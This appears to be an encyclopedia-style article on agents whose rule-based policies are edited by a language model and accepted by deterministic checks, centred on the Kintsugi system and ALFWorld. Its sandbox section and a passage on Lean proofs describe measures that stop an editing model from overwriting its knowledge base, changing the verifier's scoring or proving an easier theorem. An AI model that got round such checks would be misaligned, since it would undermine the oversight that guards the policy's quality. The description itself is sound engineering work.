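# Agent policies edited by language models and accepted by deterministic checks

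## Agents, policies and the two jobs of proposing and checking

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes an action until it reaches a goal or runs out of steps. Its policy is the rule or program that maps its current state and goal to its next action. A policy can be a page of if-then rules, a piece of code or the weights of a neural network. Since 2022 many researchers have used a large language model as the policy. They describe the situation to the model in text and carry out the action it writes back.

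In a smaller family of systems, the model reads records of trial runs and proposes changes to a knowledge base, an explicit collection of rules and facts, but never picks an action. Ordinary software applies and tests each change, then keeps or discards it. The accepted rules run without the model. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the most fully developed example, a system for text games, simulated shopping and robot-arm tasks.

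### Heating a cup

This section introduces the vocabulary through one household task from ALFWorld, a benchmark in which an agent does housework by typing commands. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it by joining a text-game engine to a simulator of household rooms. There are six kinds of task: put an object somewhere, put two of them somewhere, examine one under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool one and then put it away. The benchmark has 3,553 training games and a test set of 134 games in rooms that no training game uses. Of the test games, 23 are heating tasks.

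The game states the goal in a sentence made from a template, such as "heat some cup and put it in cabinet". It lists the room's receptacles (its word for anything that can hold an object), and the agent types commands like "go to microwave 1" or "open cabinet 1". Each command gets a short reply, such as a list of the contents when the agent opens a cabinet, or only "Nothing happens" when a command fails or changes nothing. *Multi$^2$* (2026) states that the game can also list the commands it would currently accept, and that it rewards the agent only for completing the whole instruction, so an agent that heats the cup and then leaves it on the counter scores zero.

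The text game's engine keeps a state, which is a set of predicates, or statements about objects that are either true or false. When the player is at a closed microwave with a mug inside, the state includes at(player, microwave), in(mug, microwave), closed(microwave) and openable(microwave). The command to open the microwave replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave). The agent cannot read this state. It learns only what is at its current location and what its last command did, so it has to keep its own record of where it has looked and what it found.

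A rollout is a step-by-step record of one run of a policy in an environment. It is the sequence $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, g)$ of states $s$ and actions $a$, with the goal $g$. A skill is a named routine that the policy can call without spelling out its parts. In the simulated kitchen, for example, the skill "heat" means putting the object in the microwave and turning it on. On a robot arm, a skill such as grasping would cover a good deal of motor control.

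In a successful rollout of the cup task in Kintsugi, the agent makes seven decisions. It searches receptacles it has not yet visited until it sees a cup, takes the cup, goes to the microwave, heats the cup, carries it to the cabinet, opens the cabinet and puts the cup inside. It can use up to fifty commands.

### A model at every step, or rules settled beforehand

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known way to play such a game with a language model. Its policy is $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The agent's actions also include "thoughts", sentences that don't change the game but stay in the context and so influence later choices. A typical thought breaks the goal into steps or notes that the cup is now hot. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the agent beat earlier trained agents on ALFWorld by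 34 percentage points.

That is a strong result for so little preparation, but it is much less clear what the resulting policy consists of. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the ALFWorld success to close similarity between the worked examples and the test task, and found that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could undermine it. If such an agent keeps trying to put a cup into a closed cabinet, there is no particular line to correct. One can reword the prompt, which may not help, or retrain the model.

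When the rules are settled beforehand, Cao and colleagues instead write the action as $a_t = E(K, s_t, g)$, where $K$ is the knowledge base and $E$ is the executor, a program that reads the knowledge base and emits actions. The executor is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. They also require that $\operatorname{Trace}(a_t) \subseteq K$, so every action must lead back to identifiable entries in the knowledge base. For instance, the command to open the cabinet comes from a rule that fires when the agent holds the heated cup, stands at the goal receptacle and finds it closed. If the cup never gets into the cabinet, an engineer can look up which rule failed to fire.

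Shridhar and colleagues had already written a rule-based expert for ALFWorld to produce demonstrations for their learning agent. For heating tasks, it worked through six subgoals: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the receptacle, and place the object. They called designing such experts "relatively straightforward", so a good score from a symbolic policy on this benchmark is not very surprising in itself. The claim that a language model can supply the rules, through a channel that software controls, is more interesting.

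Shridhar and colleagues also found that a fully deterministic agent tends to keep repeating the same wrong command, because a failed command returns no useful information. Their learning agent got past this by trying other wordings after a failure. An executor of fixed rules cannot improvise in this way, so it needs its recovery behaviour written in advance. In Kintsugi, part of that behaviour is a fallback to the game's list of acceptable commands.

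### Three places where reasoning happens

An agent like ReAct does all its reasoning in the model call before each action. Cao and colleagues split the work into diagnosis, acceptance and action, and use the language model only for diagnosis.

Suppose the agent reaches the cabinet with the hot cup and repeatedly tries to put the cup inside while the door is closed. After the rollout, the language model, acting as editor, reads the record and hypothesizes that navigation and grasping worked but the policy lacks a rule for opening the goal receptacle. It proposes a typed edit, which specifies where to change the policy, what operation to perform and what content to use, in a fixed format that software can check.

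Two deterministic programs decide whether to accept an edit. The applier checks the edit's form. For example, it rejects a rule that refers to a nonexistent predicate before any test game is run. The verifier then runs the changed policy on test tasks and decides whether the edit stays. Roughly, the edit must improve behaviour on the failing cases without worsening it on a protected set of other cases. Here that means better results with closed containers and no new failures with open ones. The rule reaches the executor only after passing both checks. The executor performs the third kind of reasoning, from the current state to the next action.

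Cao and colleagues call the editor "a proposal module, not an oracle". If the editor gets a diagnosis wrong and the verifier catches it, the knowledge base stays unchanged and only some computing time is lost. No later check catches a bug in the applier, the verifier or the executor, so these three programs must be trustworthy. The test tasks and the interface contract, which people supply, must be trustworthy too. The contract describes what the agent can observe, which actions or skills it can call and how the environment measures success. The editor must also be unable to alter the checks. Kintsugi lets it write to only two files, the knowledge base and its own notes.

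A good checker can compensate for a poor proposer, but only up to a point, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one proposal in ten is a real improvement and the checker accepts all of those. If it never accepts a bad edit, the poor proposer only slows things down, to about ten attempts for each success. If it wrongly accepts 5% of the bad edits, then out of 1,000 proposals it keeps 100 good ones and 45 bad ones, so nearly a third of the accepted edits are bad. With a proposer that is right half the time, the same checker keeps 500 good edits and 25 bad ones, and under 5% of the accepted edits are bad. The weaker the proposer, then, the more the checker's errors matter. If the proposer never suggests an improvement, even a perfect checker can only keep bad edits out, and the policy never improves.

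How much to check is a design choice. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) also uses a language model to edit an explicit policy, but it selects edits on more than task score. It adds questions about how the environment works and tests of whether the recorded mechanisms predict the consequences of actions, because a policy can score well in a way that works only under the original conditions.

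### Where the division of labour came from

The practice of testing a rule change against stored cases is more than forty years old. Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, had rules written by hand, and a rule that fixed one case could break others without anyone noticing. TEIRESIAS, a tool of the 1970s, helped a physician write a new rule to correct a wrong conclusion, but it did not directly measure how the rule affected cases the system had already handled. SEEK, the program described in *A System for Empirical Experimentation with Expert Knowledge* (Politakis and Weiss, 1982), added that measurement. It worked on a diagnostic system for rheumatic diseases, using a library of patient cases with recorded correct diagnoses.

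In their main example, the system recognised only 9 of 33 cases of mixed connective tissue disease. SEEK's heuristics pointed to Rule 56, which required three major findings before the disease counted as possible, and suggested lowering the number. The designer tried two. SEEK reran the whole library, and correct diagnoses of the disease rose from 9 to 17 while correct diagnoses among the other 88 cases stayed at 80. SEEK was thus already testing whether a change improved the target group without harming the remaining cases. However, a person made the final decision and could accept or reject the change on medical grounds, whatever the counts. SEEK used no language model, and the diagnostic rules ran by themselves. *SEEK2* (Ginsberg, Weiss and Politakis, 1985) automated more of the process and added a dedicated language for stating refinement knowledge.

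Ripple-down rules, a method from the same period, made the check part of writing a rule. Each rule kept the case that had prompted it, called its cornerstone case. An expert who added an exception had to pick a condition that distinguished the new case from the cornerstone case, so that the correction could not undo the earlier decision. Here too, a person proposed the rules and no model acted.

Research on automatic programming produced a tighter loop, counterexample-guided synthesis. A generator proposes a program, a checker searches for an input on which it fails, and the generator must handle that input in its next attempt. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop with a language model as the generator. Its "policies" are access rules, written in the Cedar language, that determine who may do what in an application. The checker compares a proposed policy with a fixed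 target over all possible requests. When it finds a mismatch, it can return a concrete request that the policy wrongly allows or denies. On 200 cases with an independent reference answer, the loop produced an equivalent policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Cedar's software can apply the finished rules, so no model has to judge individual requests.

*AutoCedar* also gives an example of a mistake that a checker cannot catch. A musician wants to let her band members download her new album. If the vocabulary records only that a user has the role "band member", the rule admits members of any band, and no later check can detect the mistake because every later check uses the same vocabulary. A reviewer has to notice it, and in AutoCedar the reviewer may be a person or another model.

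The language-model systems of 2022 and 2023 kept the idea of an explicit, executable policy, but not the strict check before a policy is accepted. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write a short Python program for each new command to a robot. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) treats this as the work that crystallised the approach. Before running a program, the system checked its text for import statements and a few other dangerous constructs, but did not check whether the program would do the job. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that "we cannot tell if a response will be correct a priori". In simulation, on unfamiliar instructions, the programs succeeded in 80% of trials on multi-step tasks and 62% on tasks that needed spatial reasoning. The model also stayed in use at run time, since it wrote new code for every command and some programs called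 it again while they ran. One loop looks up the leftmost block on every pass, and each time a model-written routine has to interpret the phrase.

Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, came closer to accumulating a policy. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 chose its own tasks, wrote programs for them, revised the programs using error messages and game feedback, and stored the successful ones in a library of skills. The acceptance test was a second instance of GPT-4, which judged from the agent's state whether the task was complete. Wang and colleagues chose this to avoid hand-coding a success check for every new task in an open-ended game, but the second instance can make the same kinds of mistake as the first. In a fresh world, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in two of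 three attempts, after an average of 36 rounds. Even with the library, GPT-4 was still planning and writing code during the test.

An agent policy counts as edited by a language model and accepted by deterministic checks only if it meets three conditions. The model runs only between rollouts, when it proposes edits. Deterministic software decides which edits enter the knowledge base, using criteria fixed in advance. In deployment, the executor acts on the accepted knowledge base alone and calls no model, unlike in compiled workflows that keep a few model calls at fixed points.

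## A knowledge base that can be executed

Kintsugi's policy is a text file in YAML, a plain format of nested keys and values. An engineer can read the file, and the executor runs the same file to choose actions. Cao and colleagues divide the file into nine layers. S0 describes where the agent's observations come from, and L0 to L7 hold task knowledge that the editor can change.

Each entry has the form

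$$e = (\ell, k, \text{type}, \text{content}, \text{prov}).$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $k$ is the entry's name within that layer, and the type determines which fields the entry must have. The content is the part that the executor uses. The last field, provenance, records which rollouts or accepted edits the entry came from. For example, an entry for an action must give the action's requirements, its effects and the skill that carries it out. If the skill takes an object and a receptacle but the entry supplies only an object, software can reject the entry without running a game.

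### The nine layers

In ALFWorld, the source (S0) is the game's text and its list of acceptable commands. In one game reproduced in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), the agent starts in a bedroom and its task is to put a mug in a desk. Of the twenty commands on the opening list, eighteen send the agent to a place in the room, such as a shelf or the safe, and the other two are "inventory" and "look". None of them involves a mug, because the agent has not found one yet.

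Grounding (L0) turns the text into a record of the situation. In a sample game from Shridhar and colleagues, the agent moves and gets the reply "You arrive at loc 9. The drawer 5 is closed." Grounding would set the current receptacle to drawer 5 and mark it as closed. It also tracks what the agent is holding and what the agent has seen in each place.

Predicates (L1) are yes-or-no tests on this record. For example, `holds_target` is true when the agent has the object the task requires, and `current_openable_closed` is true when the agent is at an openable container that is closed.

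The ontology (L2) holds facts about kinds of things, which stay the same from game to game: a microwave heats, a fridge cools, a sink basin cleans, a cabinet opens. It also holds spatial priors, which are guesses about where a type of object is likely to be.

Operators (L3) describe what an action requires and what it changes. For example, to put an object in a receptacle, the agent must be holding the object, and the receptacle must be open if it can be opened. Afterwards, the object is in the receptacle and the agent's hand is empty.

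Policy schemas (L4) make the decisions. In ALFWorld most of them are rules with a condition and an action, such as DepositHeld, which places the held object in the goal receptacle.

Monitors and recovery rules (L5) detect when something has gone wrong and respond. The ALFWorld example is the fallback to the game's list of acceptable commands. Part of this fallback is in the executor's code rather than the file, so an action it produces cannot be traced entirely to the knowledge base, a small exception to the requirement that every action originate there.

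Experience (L6) is the archive of rollouts, accepted and rejected edits, and test results.

Goals (L7) break a task into steps. The game's own goal condition describes only how things must end up. *NeSyPr* (2025) reproduces the condition for a task that asks for a hot egg in the garbage can:

$$\exists r\, \exists o:\ \text{heatable}(o) \wedge \text{egg}(o) \wedge \text{garbagecan}(r) \wedge \text{ishot}(o) \wedge \text{inreceptacle}(o, r).$$

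This formula has no term for a microwave, but the L7 schema for heating tasks supplies the missing steps in order, including going to the microwave and opening it.

### How the executor chooses an action

At each step the executor updates the record from the latest reply, evaluates the predicates, and goes through the rules in order of priority, highest first. It stops at the first rule whose condition is true. If the rules in that order have conditions $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ and actions $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_n$, the choice is

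$$a_t = \text{bind}(\alpha_i, s_t), \qquad i = \min\{\, j : c_j(s_t, g) \text{ is true} \,\}.$$

The function "bind" turns a general action, such as OPEN, into a specific command, such as "open cabinet 1". The executor sends the command to the game, and the cycle starts again with the reply. Binding also keeps the rules independent of the game's wording, so the same rule works in versions with different command formats if the binding is changed. Shridhar and colleagues' sample games use "put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1", while the version that Cao and colleagues used takes "move cup 2 to cabinet 1".

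This way of running rules is much older than language models. *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, from 1994, describes agents that scan an ordered list from the top and act on the first true condition. It also says that each action should tend to make some condition higher in the list true. An agent built this way can recover from setbacks and skip steps that are already done. If it drops a cup, for example, a lower rule takes over and picks the cup up again. Kintsugi requires each rule to have an explicit priority, but its format checks do not enforce the 1994 paper's principle, so only test runs can show whether following the list makes progress.

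The table shows the cup task's seven rules in sequence. Cao and colleagues give this sequence and the full condition of OpenGoalRecep. The other conditions and some of the commands are reconstructed from their lists of predicates and from sample games.

| Rule | True when it fires | Command | Other entries involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchUnvisited | no cup seen yet, some places unvisited | go to countertop 1 | where cups tend to be (L2) |
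| GrabTarget | cup in view, hand empty | take cup 2 from countertop 1 | contents of the countertop (L0) |
| GoToProcessTool | cup held but not hot, agent elsewhere | go to microwave 1 | microwaves heat (L2) |
| ProcessHere | cup held, agent at the microwave | heat cup 2 with microwave 1 | heating step of the task (L7) |
| TransportToGoal | hot cup held, agent elsewhere | go to cabinet 1 | cabinet as the goal (L7) |
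| OpenGoalRecep | task ends in a deposit, cup ready, agent at the goal, container closed | open cabinet 1 | cabinets open (L2) |
| DepositHeld | cup ready, agent at the goal | move cup 2 to cabinet 1 | binding for "put" |

The sequence has no rule for opening the microwave, although the L7 schema lists that step. The mismatch is harmless here because the game treats heating as a single command.

For every action, the executor stores a trace, the set of entries it used to read the situation, select the action and bind it to a command. The trace of "open cabinet 1" would contain the OpenGoalRecep rule, its four predicates, the fact that cabinets open, and the task schema that made this cabinet the goal. When a run fails, the point where it stopped narrows the search for the cause. If the agent never finds the cup, the fault is probably in grounding or the spatial priors. If it reaches the microwave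 and the cup stays cold, the fault is probably in the facts about tools or in a binding.

However, a trace can list only entries that exist. If a rule such as OpenGoalRecep is missing, the editor has to infer the gap from the rules that fired in its place.

The order of the rules also makes them harder to understand than they look. A rule fires only when its own condition is true and every condition above it is false. DepositHeld doesn't need to check whether the cabinet is open, as long as OpenGoalRecep is above it. If someone swaps the two, the agent gets stuck at the cabinet, even though the text of both rules is unchanged.

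### Which layers do the work

To find out what each layer contributes, Cao and colleagues froze the finished ALFWorld knowledge base, disabled one layer at a time and ran 120 games without retraining. They also ran 2,787 queries against the knowledge base and checked 255 task decompositions, in case a layer had effects that the games did not reveal.

| Layer disabled | Games solved (of 120) | Other results |
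|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | all queries and decompositions correct |
| Source (S0) | 0 | – |
| Grounding (L0) | 0 | – |
| Predicates (L1) | 0 | – |
| Ontology (L2) | 0 | 2,232 queries correct |
| Operators (L3) | 120 | probe of action effects falls from 11/11 to 0/11 |
| Policy schemas (L4) | 0 | queries and decompositions unaffected |
| Recovery (L5) | 120 | probe with an invalid command falls from 1/1 to 0/1 |
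| Goals (L7) | 40 | 2,130 queries correct, no decompositions |

Several of the zeros were close to inevitable, because any program fails without its inputs or its decision rules. Without grounding, the agent never learns where it is. With the predicates set to false, no rule with a real condition can fire, and with the rules removed, only a fallback that types "look" remains. These results confirm that the executor depends on the layers and has no hidden policy that could take over, but they show little about how much useful knowledge each layer holds.

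The ontology contains facts about the world. In a finer test on 48 games, removing only the affordances, the facts about which actions suit which objects, left 23 successes. Removing the spatial priors made no difference, presumably because fifty commands are enough to search a room in any order. The priors might matter in a larger building or under a tighter command limit.

Without goals, the agent still solved a third of the games. About the same share of the test set, 41 of 134 games, requires only moving one or two objects. The solved games may well be these simple ones, but Cao and colleagues do not break the figure down.

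Cao and colleagues describe the typed layers as "load-bearing", but for operators their own result is evidence against this, at least in ALFWorld. The rules already contain the information about actions that the executor needs. For example, L3 lists an open cabinet as a precondition for putting something in it, and a rule in L4 in effect repeats the requirement. The executor needs only the rule. This duplication makes maintenance harder, because an engineer could make an operator entry wrong and every game would still succeed, but a later reader who trusted the entry would be misled. L3 would matter much more in a system that planned by searching through action effects.

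The evidence on recovery is thin because the probe consists of a single case, and games in which every command is valid cannot show the value of a recovery rule. Cao and colleagues did not test the effect of removing experience (L6). They compare the empty starting policy, which solved none of the 134 test games, with the finished one, which solved them all. That comparison measures the whole learning process and does not isolate the effect of the experience archive, which the executor does not need in order to act.

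When Kintsugi built its ALFWorld rules from an empty start, all thirteen accepted edits added rules. The code for grounding, predicates and skills came with the interface contract, so some of the layers the agent cannot do without were largely in place before learning began.

The division of work between file and executor can also vary. A second knowledge base, built with the weaker model GPT-4o as editor, consists of six task schemas and four policy schemas instead of a table of rules. The executor compiles these schemas into behaviour, and this version also solved every test game. Ten entries are enough only because the executor contains the code to interpret them, so a fair estimate of the model's contribution has to consider that code as well as the file.

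### Free-form programs as the alternative

A language model could instead write the policy as an ordinary program. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complete Python policies for 16 single-player text games, with up to 256 rounds of revision, and the finished programs ran without a model. GPT-5.2, choosing its own moves at high reasoning effort, did worse than the programs on three games, better on five and equally well on eight. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640.

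Generalized planning is the closest comparison to rule lists. Its aim is one program that solves every task in a planning domain. The domain lists the predicates, and the actions with their preconditions and effects, in a standard language called PDDL. Each task adds objects, a starting state and a goal. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to summarise a domain, propose a strategy that needed no search, and write the strategy as a Python function. They ran the function on training tasks and returned any errors to GPT-4 up to four times.

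They compared GPT-4's programs with PG3, an earlier method that searches for an ordered list of rules, much like the list in Kintsugi. PG3's lists solved every test task in six of the seven domains. One of these six domains is Spanner, in which a man walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners that each work only once, and tightens the nuts at the end. GPT-4 tended to miss that the corridor was one-way, and its programs solved 10% of the tasks. Three short rules are enough: pick up any spanner here, otherwise tighten any loose nut here, otherwise walk on. The rules need no explicit loop, because the executor returns to the top of the list after each action.

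The seventh domain, Heavy, reversed the result. The agent must stack items in a box, and an item can go only on top of a heavier one. PG3 solved no tasks and GPT-4's programs solved 60%, or all of them when the researchers skipped the requests for a summary and a strategy. The agent has to start with the heaviest item, but the domain states only which of two items is heavier. It needs an $x$ such that

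$$\forall y \neq x:\ \text{heavier}(x, y).$$

Python can find the heaviest remaining item with a short loop, whereas PG3's rules cannot express this. Kintsugi's conditions can refer only to predicates and declared helper tests, so someone would have to supply "heaviest remaining item" as one of those. The typed form therefore lacks computation within a single decision, such as comparing all the objects, counting them or working through a chain of dependencies. Where Kintsugi needs such computation, the executor does it. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the executor works back from the requested item through the recipes to find the next missing ingredient.

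The freedom of Python gives programs more ways to fail. Among the errors that GPT-4's programs made on training tasks, 40% were crashes, 13% were badly formed plans and another 13% were programs that never finished. The remaining 34% were well-formed plans that did not work. Because Kintsugi's entries are typed, its applier would catch many errors of form before any run. A decision that only tests a finite list of conditions also cannot run forever, though the agent can still repeat a useless command until its steps run out. Free code usually gets lighter checks. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), in which a model writes Python policies for several agents that share an environment, checks the program's syntax and makes a short trial run before the full evaluation.

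Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) later produced much better programs, but these still came "without any guarantees". In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, they had the model debug its strategy as pseudocode before writing any Python. Their best setup solved 82% of test tasks on average across 17 domains. With a closely related setup, the best program in each of 14 domains solved every test task, and the researchers established by hand that these programs work for tasks of any size.

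The same experiments also show that predicate names affect GPT-4o's performance. When Stein and colleagues disguised seven domains with new but meaningful names, so that a ferry became a squirrel carrying nuts, GPT-4o's average stayed at 76%. It fell to 35% with meaningless names, such as "predicate" and a number. A name like `at_goal_recep` probably helps Kintsugi's editor in the same way, although the executor would run just as well with a meaningless one.

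In 2026 the group replaced the hand analysis with proofs. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write both the program and a proof in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical arguments. For a program $\pi$, the theorem is

$$\forall s, g:\ \text{Valid}(s, g) \Rightarrow \text{Applicable}(\pi(s,g), s) \wedge \text{Goal}(\text{run}(\pi(s,g), s), g).$$

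In words, for every valid starting state and goal, each action in the plan is possible when its turn comes, and the plan ends with the goal achieved. The model completed the proof in 12 of 13 domains, taking between 9 and 54 minutes for each. It found no proof for Transport, although the program solved all the test tasks there. To stop the model from proving something easier, software checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof adds no assumptions.

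The Lean program for Spanner uses recursion, which a flat list of rules lacks. It walks along the corridor, checks all the objects at each stop for usable spanners, and updates its own copy of the state after every action. A counter limits the number of stops, so the recursion must end. A proof over infinitely many tasks is stronger than anything Kintsugi's tests can provide, and Lean rejects an action with the wrong number of arguments before anything runs. This undercuts the simple argument that knowledge bases should be typed because nobody can check free code properly.

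Such a proof requires people to state in advance which tasks count as valid. For Spanner, the requirements include a corridor without loops and at least as many spanners as nuts. The proof also requires an exact model of every action, and the program needs the whole starting state because it writes out the complete plan before the first step. An ALFWorld agent does not know where the cup is until it has looked, and there is no exact model of what happens when a robot arm grips a handle. A rule list that chooses one action after each observation suits these conditions better. Its small, named entries also make it easier for an engineer to find which piece of knowledge led to an action and change only that piece. A correctness proof does not help with either when the environment changes and the program has to change with it.

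## How the language model proposes an edit

Kintsugi improves its knowledge base in rounds. Each round starts with the executor playing a set of games under the current policy. At every step it records the game's text, the state it extracted, the value of each predicate, the rule it chose, the command it sent and the reply. Software condenses these rollouts into a short summary with the success rate, the average number of steps, the rules that fired, the commands the game rejected and a sample of failed runs.

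The editor, GPT-5.5 in the main experiments, reads the summary and examines both successful and failed runs, because a success can contain wasted steps or a lucky recovery, and a failure can contain steps worth keeping. It then decides which layer of the knowledge base is at fault, using the traces to narrow the search. Cao and colleagues also give some rules of thumb. An overlooked condition suggests a missing predicate or precondition, poorly ordered actions suggest a fault in the policy schemas, and an agent that gets stuck without reacting probably needs a monitor or a recovery rule.

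Each layer allows only certain operations, so the choice of layer limits which edits the editor can propose. The editor writes its diagnosis in a notes file and proposes a typed edit. The applier makes the change, and the verifier runs the games again. If the applier rejects the edit, the editor can use the error message to correct it. If the edit applies but fails the verifier's tests, the software restores the previous knowledge base and logs the failed proposal.

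### The sandbox

The editor works inside a sandbox, a directory with restricted permissions that holds the current knowledge base, the notes file and read-only copies of code: the definition of the edit format, the applier, the verifier, and ALFWorld's grounding, predicates, rules and skills. The editor may read all of these files but may write only to `kb.yaml` and `notes.md`, and the only command it may run starts the verifier. It cannot access finished knowledge bases or results from earlier runs. The prompt includes the target success rate and an instruction to work from current failures instead of reproducing an old solution.

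The editor can read the code, so it can look up which predicates exist and which commands each skill sends instead of guessing. It can also see how the verifier scores a candidate, but it cannot change the scoring.

A program with permission to write `kb.yaml` could replace the whole file instead of making a typed edit. Cao and colleagues therefore count a proposal only if the log holds both a typed edit and a decision on it. A change to Python code can serve as a prototype, but they do not count it as learned knowledge until a typed entry expresses the same behaviour and passes the tests.

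### The form of an edit

An edit has seven fields:

$$\Delta = (\text{layer},\ \text{key},\ \text{op},\ \text{payload},\ \text{evidence},\ \text{metric},\ \text{regression set}).$$

The layer and key give the place to change, written in the file as a path such as `procedural.rules` for the list of rules or `semantic.spatial_priors.cup` for the places where cups tend to be. The operation ("op") is the kind of change, and the payload is the new content. The evidence field lists the rollouts that prompted the edit, the metric is the number that should improve, and the regression set contains cases where success must not fall.

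The editor also has to write down the effect it expects from the edit. That expectation determines the focused bank, which is the set of test tasks on which the edit should improve performance, so the editor has some influence over its own test.

The operation must come from a closed list, which varies somewhat between benchmarks. Cao and colleagues name twelve operations:

| Operation | Effect |
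|---|---|
| `add_predicate`, `modify_threshold` | adds a yes-or-no test, or moves the numerical limit that a test uses |
| `add_object_fact` | records a fact, such as that cabinets open |
| `add_operator_schema` | describes what an action requires and changes |
| `add_rule`, `modify_rule_guard`, `modify_priority` | adds a rule, changes its condition or moves it in the order |
| `add_policy_schema` | adds a larger pattern of decisions for the executor to compile |
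| `add_skill`, `extend_skill_body` | adds a routine or lengthens one |
| `add_monitor` | adds a check for trouble |
| `add_task_schema` | lists the steps of a kind of task |

None of the twelve deletes a whole entry. The editor can disable a rule by giving it a condition that is never true, but the rule stays in the file. After years of repairs, a knowledge base could become cluttered with disabled rules.

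### Opening the cabinet

In the earlier example, the agent stands at a closed cabinet with a hot cup in its hand. Suppose the rule list already contains DepositHeld but has no rule for opening the goal receptacle. DepositHeld's condition is true, so the executor sends "move cup 2 to cabinet 1", but the command fails. The agent's record of the situation has not changed, so the same rule fires at the next step, and this can repeat until the agent has used all fifty of its commands.

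The recorded predicates narrow down the cause. The agent holds the target and is at the goal, so searching, grasping and navigation all worked. The ontology already lists cabinets as openable, and `current_openable_closed` is true, so the agent has also registered that the door is closed. The policy only lacks a decision that makes use of this information. The editor therefore assigns the failure to the policy schemas (L4) and fills in the fields like this:

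| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Layer and key | L4, rule OpenGoalRecep |
| Operation | `add_rule` |
| Payload | the rule's name, its condition and the action OPEN |
| Evidence | failed runs that ended at a closed container |
| Metric | success when the goal container is closed |
| Regression set | goal containers that are already open, receptacles that do not open, and finding and taking objects |

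The rule's condition joins four predicates:

$$\text{task\_uses\_deposit} \wedge \text{ready\_to\_deposit} \wedge \text{at\_goal\_recep} \wedge \text{current\_openable\_closed}.$$

Each condition rules out a situation in which opening would be wrong or pointless. The first excludes tasks in which the agent only examines an object under a lamp. The second makes the rule wait until the cup is hot, and the third restricts it to the goal receptacle. The fourth excludes countertops and already-open cabinets. A broader rule that opened every container would also get the cup into the cabinet, but Cao and colleagues report that edits this broad can waste steps or send invalid commands to things that do not open.

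The format also requires a priority or position for every new rule, although the example Cao and colleagues print omits one. Here the new rule must come above DepositHeld, or it would never fire.

The edit adds the rule without changing any existing ones. The executor now sends "open cabinet 1", and grounding marks the cabinet as open, which makes the fourth predicate false. On the next pass, the executor skips OpenGoalRecep and reaches DepositHeld, whose command now works.

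### From an empty scaffold to 134 games

For the main ALFWorld experiment, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a scaffold with a working interface contract and no task rules. The scaffold solved none of the 134 games. Three rounds of editing produced the complete policy:

| Round | Rules added | Games solved | Newly solved games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 41 | moving one object (24) or two (17) |
| 2 | 2 | 59 | examining an object under a lamp (18) |
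| 3 | 3 | 134 | cleaning (31), heating (23) and cooling (21) |

The first eight rules cover searching, taking, carrying, opening where necessary and depositing, so OpenGoalRecep was presumably one of them. The second round added rules for finding and using a lamp. The third added rules for going to a tool, processing the object there and returning to it if needed. Three rules are enough for cleaning, heating and cooling because they refer to "the tool for this process", and the ontology specifies which tool that is.

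As rules were added, each family of tasks went directly from entirely unsolved to entirely solved. ALFWorld builds its goals from templates, so the games in a family have different rooms and objects but need the same sequence of decisions. Adding the last missing rule therefore solves every game in the family. Thirteen rules can solve 134 games largely because the benchmark is so regular.

Picking up and placing objects in MetaWorld, a simulator of robot-arm tasks, needed more edits. One round of 27 edits raised success from 0 to 50 of 50 trials, and these edits had to add predicates and skills as well as rules. For both benchmarks, the construction record lists only accepted edits, so it doesn't show how many wrong proposals GPT-5.5 made.

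### GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o as editors

Cao and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, an older and weaker model. It kept proposing low-level rules that were malformed or fitted too closely to one situation, and it never produced a working policy.

GPT-4o then received a fuller interface contract, which the paper calls the public policy-schema contract. It describes the families of tasks and the high-level schemas that the executor can turn into commands, but contains no object locations or successful runs. Using this contract, GPT-4o built its knowledge base of ten schemas, the task schemas first and then the policy schemas, and the software accepted all ten proposals. The first nine edits left success at zero, but they passed because each added something the verifier had listed as missing from the knowledge base. The tenth raised the number of successful games from 0 to all 134. The verifier played the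 134 games once at the start and once after each edit, for a total of 1,474 games. The final score comes from the same 134 games.

GPT-5.5 took three rounds and GPT-4o took ten edits, but the two runs differ in too many ways for these counts to measure how much better GPT-5.5 is. GPT-5.5 wrote thirteen rules in groups, while GPT-4o wrote ten larger entries one at a time, with more help. Both finished with a perfect score, so the benchmark scores do not show which result is better either.

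GPT-4o's two attempts are more informative because only the contract changed between them. GPT-4o produced no working policy in the first attempt and got a perfect score in the second. The second attempt was close to filling in a form with ten blanks while software listed the ones still empty. GPT-5.5 could work out a suitable set of low-level rules, which GPT-4o could not. In this experiment, a more detailed format made up for a weaker model, but people had to understand the task well enough to name its parts and design that format.

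### A price table edited by patches

*When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) uses an even narrower format, in which a language model edits a table of target prices in a hotel-pricing simulator. The table divides time into 30 parts, inventory (the rooms left to sell) into 30 and market conditions into 10, which makes 9,000 cells. Every cell starts with the same price level.

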